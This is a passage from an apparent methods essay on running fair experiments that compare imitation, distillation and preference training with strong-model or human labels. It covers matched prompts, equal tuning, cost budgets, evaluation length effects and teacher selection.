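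Comparing many arms also risks false positives. Nine arms allow 36 pairwise comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about two would look significant even if all the recipes were equally good. The experimenter should choose the important comparisons before seeing any results. Asaria and colleagues got the best result in their text-to-speech study by repeating the preference stage on the student's newest recordings, with one failure in 78 recordings against two in 78 for the supervised version. They did not call this an improvement because it was the best of many conditions on a small test.

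### The same prompts and the same answers

Training arms on different prompts can create a difference between them that is unrelated to the method. *ForkLeft* (2026), a study of transferring abilities from an ordinary language model to one that generates text in a different way, avoided this by using the same questions in every arm, all of which the teacher had answered correctly and the student incorrectly. One student learned from the correct answers by imitation, another from the teacher's probabilities for each token, and a third from both. The two single methods scored about the same on most tests. Adding the teacher's probabilities to imitation improved six benchmarks, including 148 more correct answers on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. Extra practice on good questions couldn't explain the improvement, because every student had the same questions.

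To compare human and AI labels, both critics must judge the same preference pairs. Keeping the pairs constant is harder when the teacher changes, because the starting students differ and will write different answers. Using one fixed set of pairs for every student isolates the effect of the labels, but some of the answers will be unlike anything the student would write. Letting each student write its own pairs is closer to normal practice, but the interaction will include the effect of the pairs. A careful study could fix the pairs within each row of the table and let them differ between rows. In either case, leaving the strong model's own text out of the pairs prevents students from learning to imitate it during the preference stage.

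Fine-tuning one copy of the student on only the chosen answers is a control that takes little extra work to add to any arm with labels. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) includes this control for models that learn to reconstruct a strong model's hidden reasoning from its visible final answer. One model was trained with DPO to prefer genuine reasoning to synthetic reasoning, and another was trained only to imitate the genuine reasoning. Both then reconstructed reasoning for the same questions, and the same small student was trained on each set of reconstructions.

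The DPO reconstructions resembled the source models' reasoning more closely and were more useful as training data, so contrasting genuine with synthetic reasoning had some benefit beyond imitation. However, the label only recorded where each text came from, so no critic chose between answers of uncertain quality. The study is a good example of the control, but it provides little evidence of how valuable a strong critic's judgment is.

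### Equal tuning

A method can win because its developers spent longer tuning it. Xie and colleagues studied a related question, whether on-policy distillation beats supervised fine-tuning when several specialist models teach one student. With an 8-billion-parameter student, changing only the learning rate shifted the validation score of supervised fine-tuning by up to 11.3 points. The best rates for methods that train on the teacher's text were about five times those for methods that train on the student's own text, so a single shared rate would have put one group at a disadvantage. The researchers tried up to five rates for every combination of method, model and task group, up to 160 configurations in total.

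They also revisited four published comparisons, from papers on the methods Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. They tuned on-policy distillation and supervised fine-tuning separately, and gave supervised fine-tuning only the teacher answers that passed a correctness check. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead in points.

| Comparison | Lead in the original paper | Lead after tuning and filtering |
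|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

The evidence in the table has two weaknesses. In the TCOD comparison, the baseline scored 65.7 in Xie and colleagues' first attempt, against 28.8 in the original paper, so most of the lead disappeared before they tuned anything. In three of the four comparisons, they tuned on the same benchmarks they report, which can inflate the scores. Still, all four leads shrank, and the same lesson applies to preference training. A developer should give every arm the same number of trial runs, choose settings on separate validation prompts, and test only the chosen version on the final prompts.

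Filtering for correct answers may also make the comparison unfair because it helps some methods more than others. In the main experiments, it raised the share of the teachers' gains that supervised fine-tuning recovered by 6.5 and 7.0 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 1.6 points for the two methods that train on the student's own text. If preference training uses the strong model's judgment, imitation can too, with the strong model writing several answers and keeping the best. Adding this arm would show whether the judgment is more useful for selecting examples or for labelling pairs.

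### Equal cost

Methods compared on the same prompts can still differ in cost. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) estimated from their own work with GPT-4o, at February 2025 prices, that an example answer cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. For human annotators, they cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per answer and Lee and colleagues' figure of $0.67 per label.

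A critic has to read more text than a teacher, as Sharma and colleagues point out, but a label can still cost less than an answer if the critic writes little. The two-to-one ratio for AI data is consistent with this. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each answer has 200, and the provider charges 1 unit for each token the model reads and 4 for each token it writes. An answer then costs $100 + 4 \times 200 = 900$ units. A label costs about 500 if the critic reads the prompt and both answers and writes a single word, but about 1,300 if it first writes 200 tokens of reasoning.

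The cost of preference training also includes the answers being ranked. At Raghavendra and colleagues' prices, the strong model's answers to all 46,000 prompts in the Sharma experiments would cost about $106. Preference training on 90% of the prompts would cost about $56 if the student wrote both answers in each pair. But Sharma and colleagues put a teacher's answer in every pair, so with a strong teacher, preference training would need all 46,000 answers as well as 41,400 labels, about $151 in total. The same money would buy about 66,000 strong-model answers for a student trained by imitation. An experimenter can equalise the prompts or the spending but usually not both, and should state which one they chose.

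Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the total number of training examples at sizes from 100 to 20,000 and varied how they were split between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Their study covered four tasks and more than 1,000 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning alone worked best. With more data, the best results usually came from using most of the examples for preference training. On summaries, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for supervised fine-tuning worked as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for it.

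These results favour preference training more than the Sharma results do, and the data may explain part of the difference. Raghavendra and colleagues compared human data only with human data, and synthetic data only with synthetic data. This rules out differences between human and synthetic data as a confound, but two human sources can still differ greatly in quality. Reddit users again wrote the example summaries, which left preference training more room to improve on them. In mathematics, where GPT-4o supplied both the example answers and the preference annotations, Raghavendra and colleagues note that even the best split sometimes gave only a modest improvement over supervised fine-tuning alone. This fits the matched-teacher pattern, though the study wasn't designed to test it.

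### Length, evaluators and side effects

Reports should give the average length of each student's answers and show a length-adjusted win rate next to the raw one. Students with similar scores can still differ greatly in answer length. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, four training methods reached nearly the same accuracy, but they shortened the student's answers by 23% to 29% in one group of tasks and lengthened them by 22% to 67% in another.

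The main evaluator should be a model that has no other role in the experiment, and a second judge and tests with checkable answers should supplement it. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* had a Google model and an OpenAI model judge the same pairs with the same instructions and in random order, and both models gave the same qualitative result.

Tests should also cover skills that the training didn't target, especially in the strong-teacher arms. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with specialist teachers of its own size, and then with 8-billion-parameter teachers. With the larger teachers, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains on a set of agent tasks. But the student's average score on other kinds of task fell 14.8 points below its starting level, compared with 5.4 points with the smaller teachers.

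### When a stronger model appears

If a developer updates the critic to a newer model but keeps the old example answers, the teacher and critic are no longer matched. Sharma and colleagues recommend that dataset maintainers number the versions of AI-written example answers and refresh them as better models come out. Papers should also name the exact versions of the teacher and the critic, since "GPT-4" covers several models released over more than a year.

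The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Song and Zheng report that in pre-training experiments, the best teacher depended on how much training the student received. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on a family of small models, found that a mid-sized teacher beat a much stronger one during pre-training, but that the small models did benefit from the stronger teacher in later training. A short trial with several teachers is therefore safer than choosing one from a ranking.

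*Ministral 3* also found that distilling from a preference-tuned teacher was always substantially better than using an earlier version that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and that the advantage persisted after the student's own preference tuning. A student can therefore pick up the results of human preferences by imitating a model trained on them, even in an arm without labels. Later preference training may not remove a difference between teachers, so two arms meant to differ only in labels must use the same version of the teacher.

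### Two objections

A small research group could afford the compute for this design. Sharma and colleagues report that one pass through all their prompts took about an hour for a 7-billion-parameter model on their hardware. Nine passes at each of three learning rates would take 27 hours per arm. Nine arms, with two more runs of each at the best setting, would take about 400 hours. This estimate is rough because preference training reads two answers per prompt. Human data would cost far more than the compute. At the prices above, people would charge $23,000 to $46,000 to answer 46,000 prompts and about $28,000 to label 41,400 pairs.

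A researcher can save money by running only the arms a claim needs. Two arms, the strong teacher with and without its labels, show whether the labels add anything beyond imitation. Two more arms with the weak teacher show whether the gain depends on the teacher. A claim about human and AI labels needs at least one arm for each, with the same teacher and the same pairs, and can often reuse public human labels. With larger models, repeating each run five times may be too expensive. Researchers can then study the interaction between teacher and labels on a small model and check the most important comparison once on the large one, while acknowledging that the balance between the two may change with model size.

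The other objection is that a practitioner who wants the best model may not care why it works. This is a fair objection for a developer who can get labels but not answers from the strong model, and the naive gain of 14 points is the right number for that developer to use.

Most developers who can ask a strong model for labels can also ask it for answers, so the strong-teacher arm is a method they could use instead. Leaving it out would lead them to choose a method that reaches 59% when one that reaches 63% was available. Knowing what caused a gain also helps developers predict later gains. A developer who believes that preference training gave the 14 points will expect a similar gain from it after switching to better example answers, and may pay for thousands of labels that add one point.

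The practitioner's objection is strongest when the two best arms have similar results. A developer choosing between recipes at 63% and 64% can take the cheaper one without working out whether the extra point is real.
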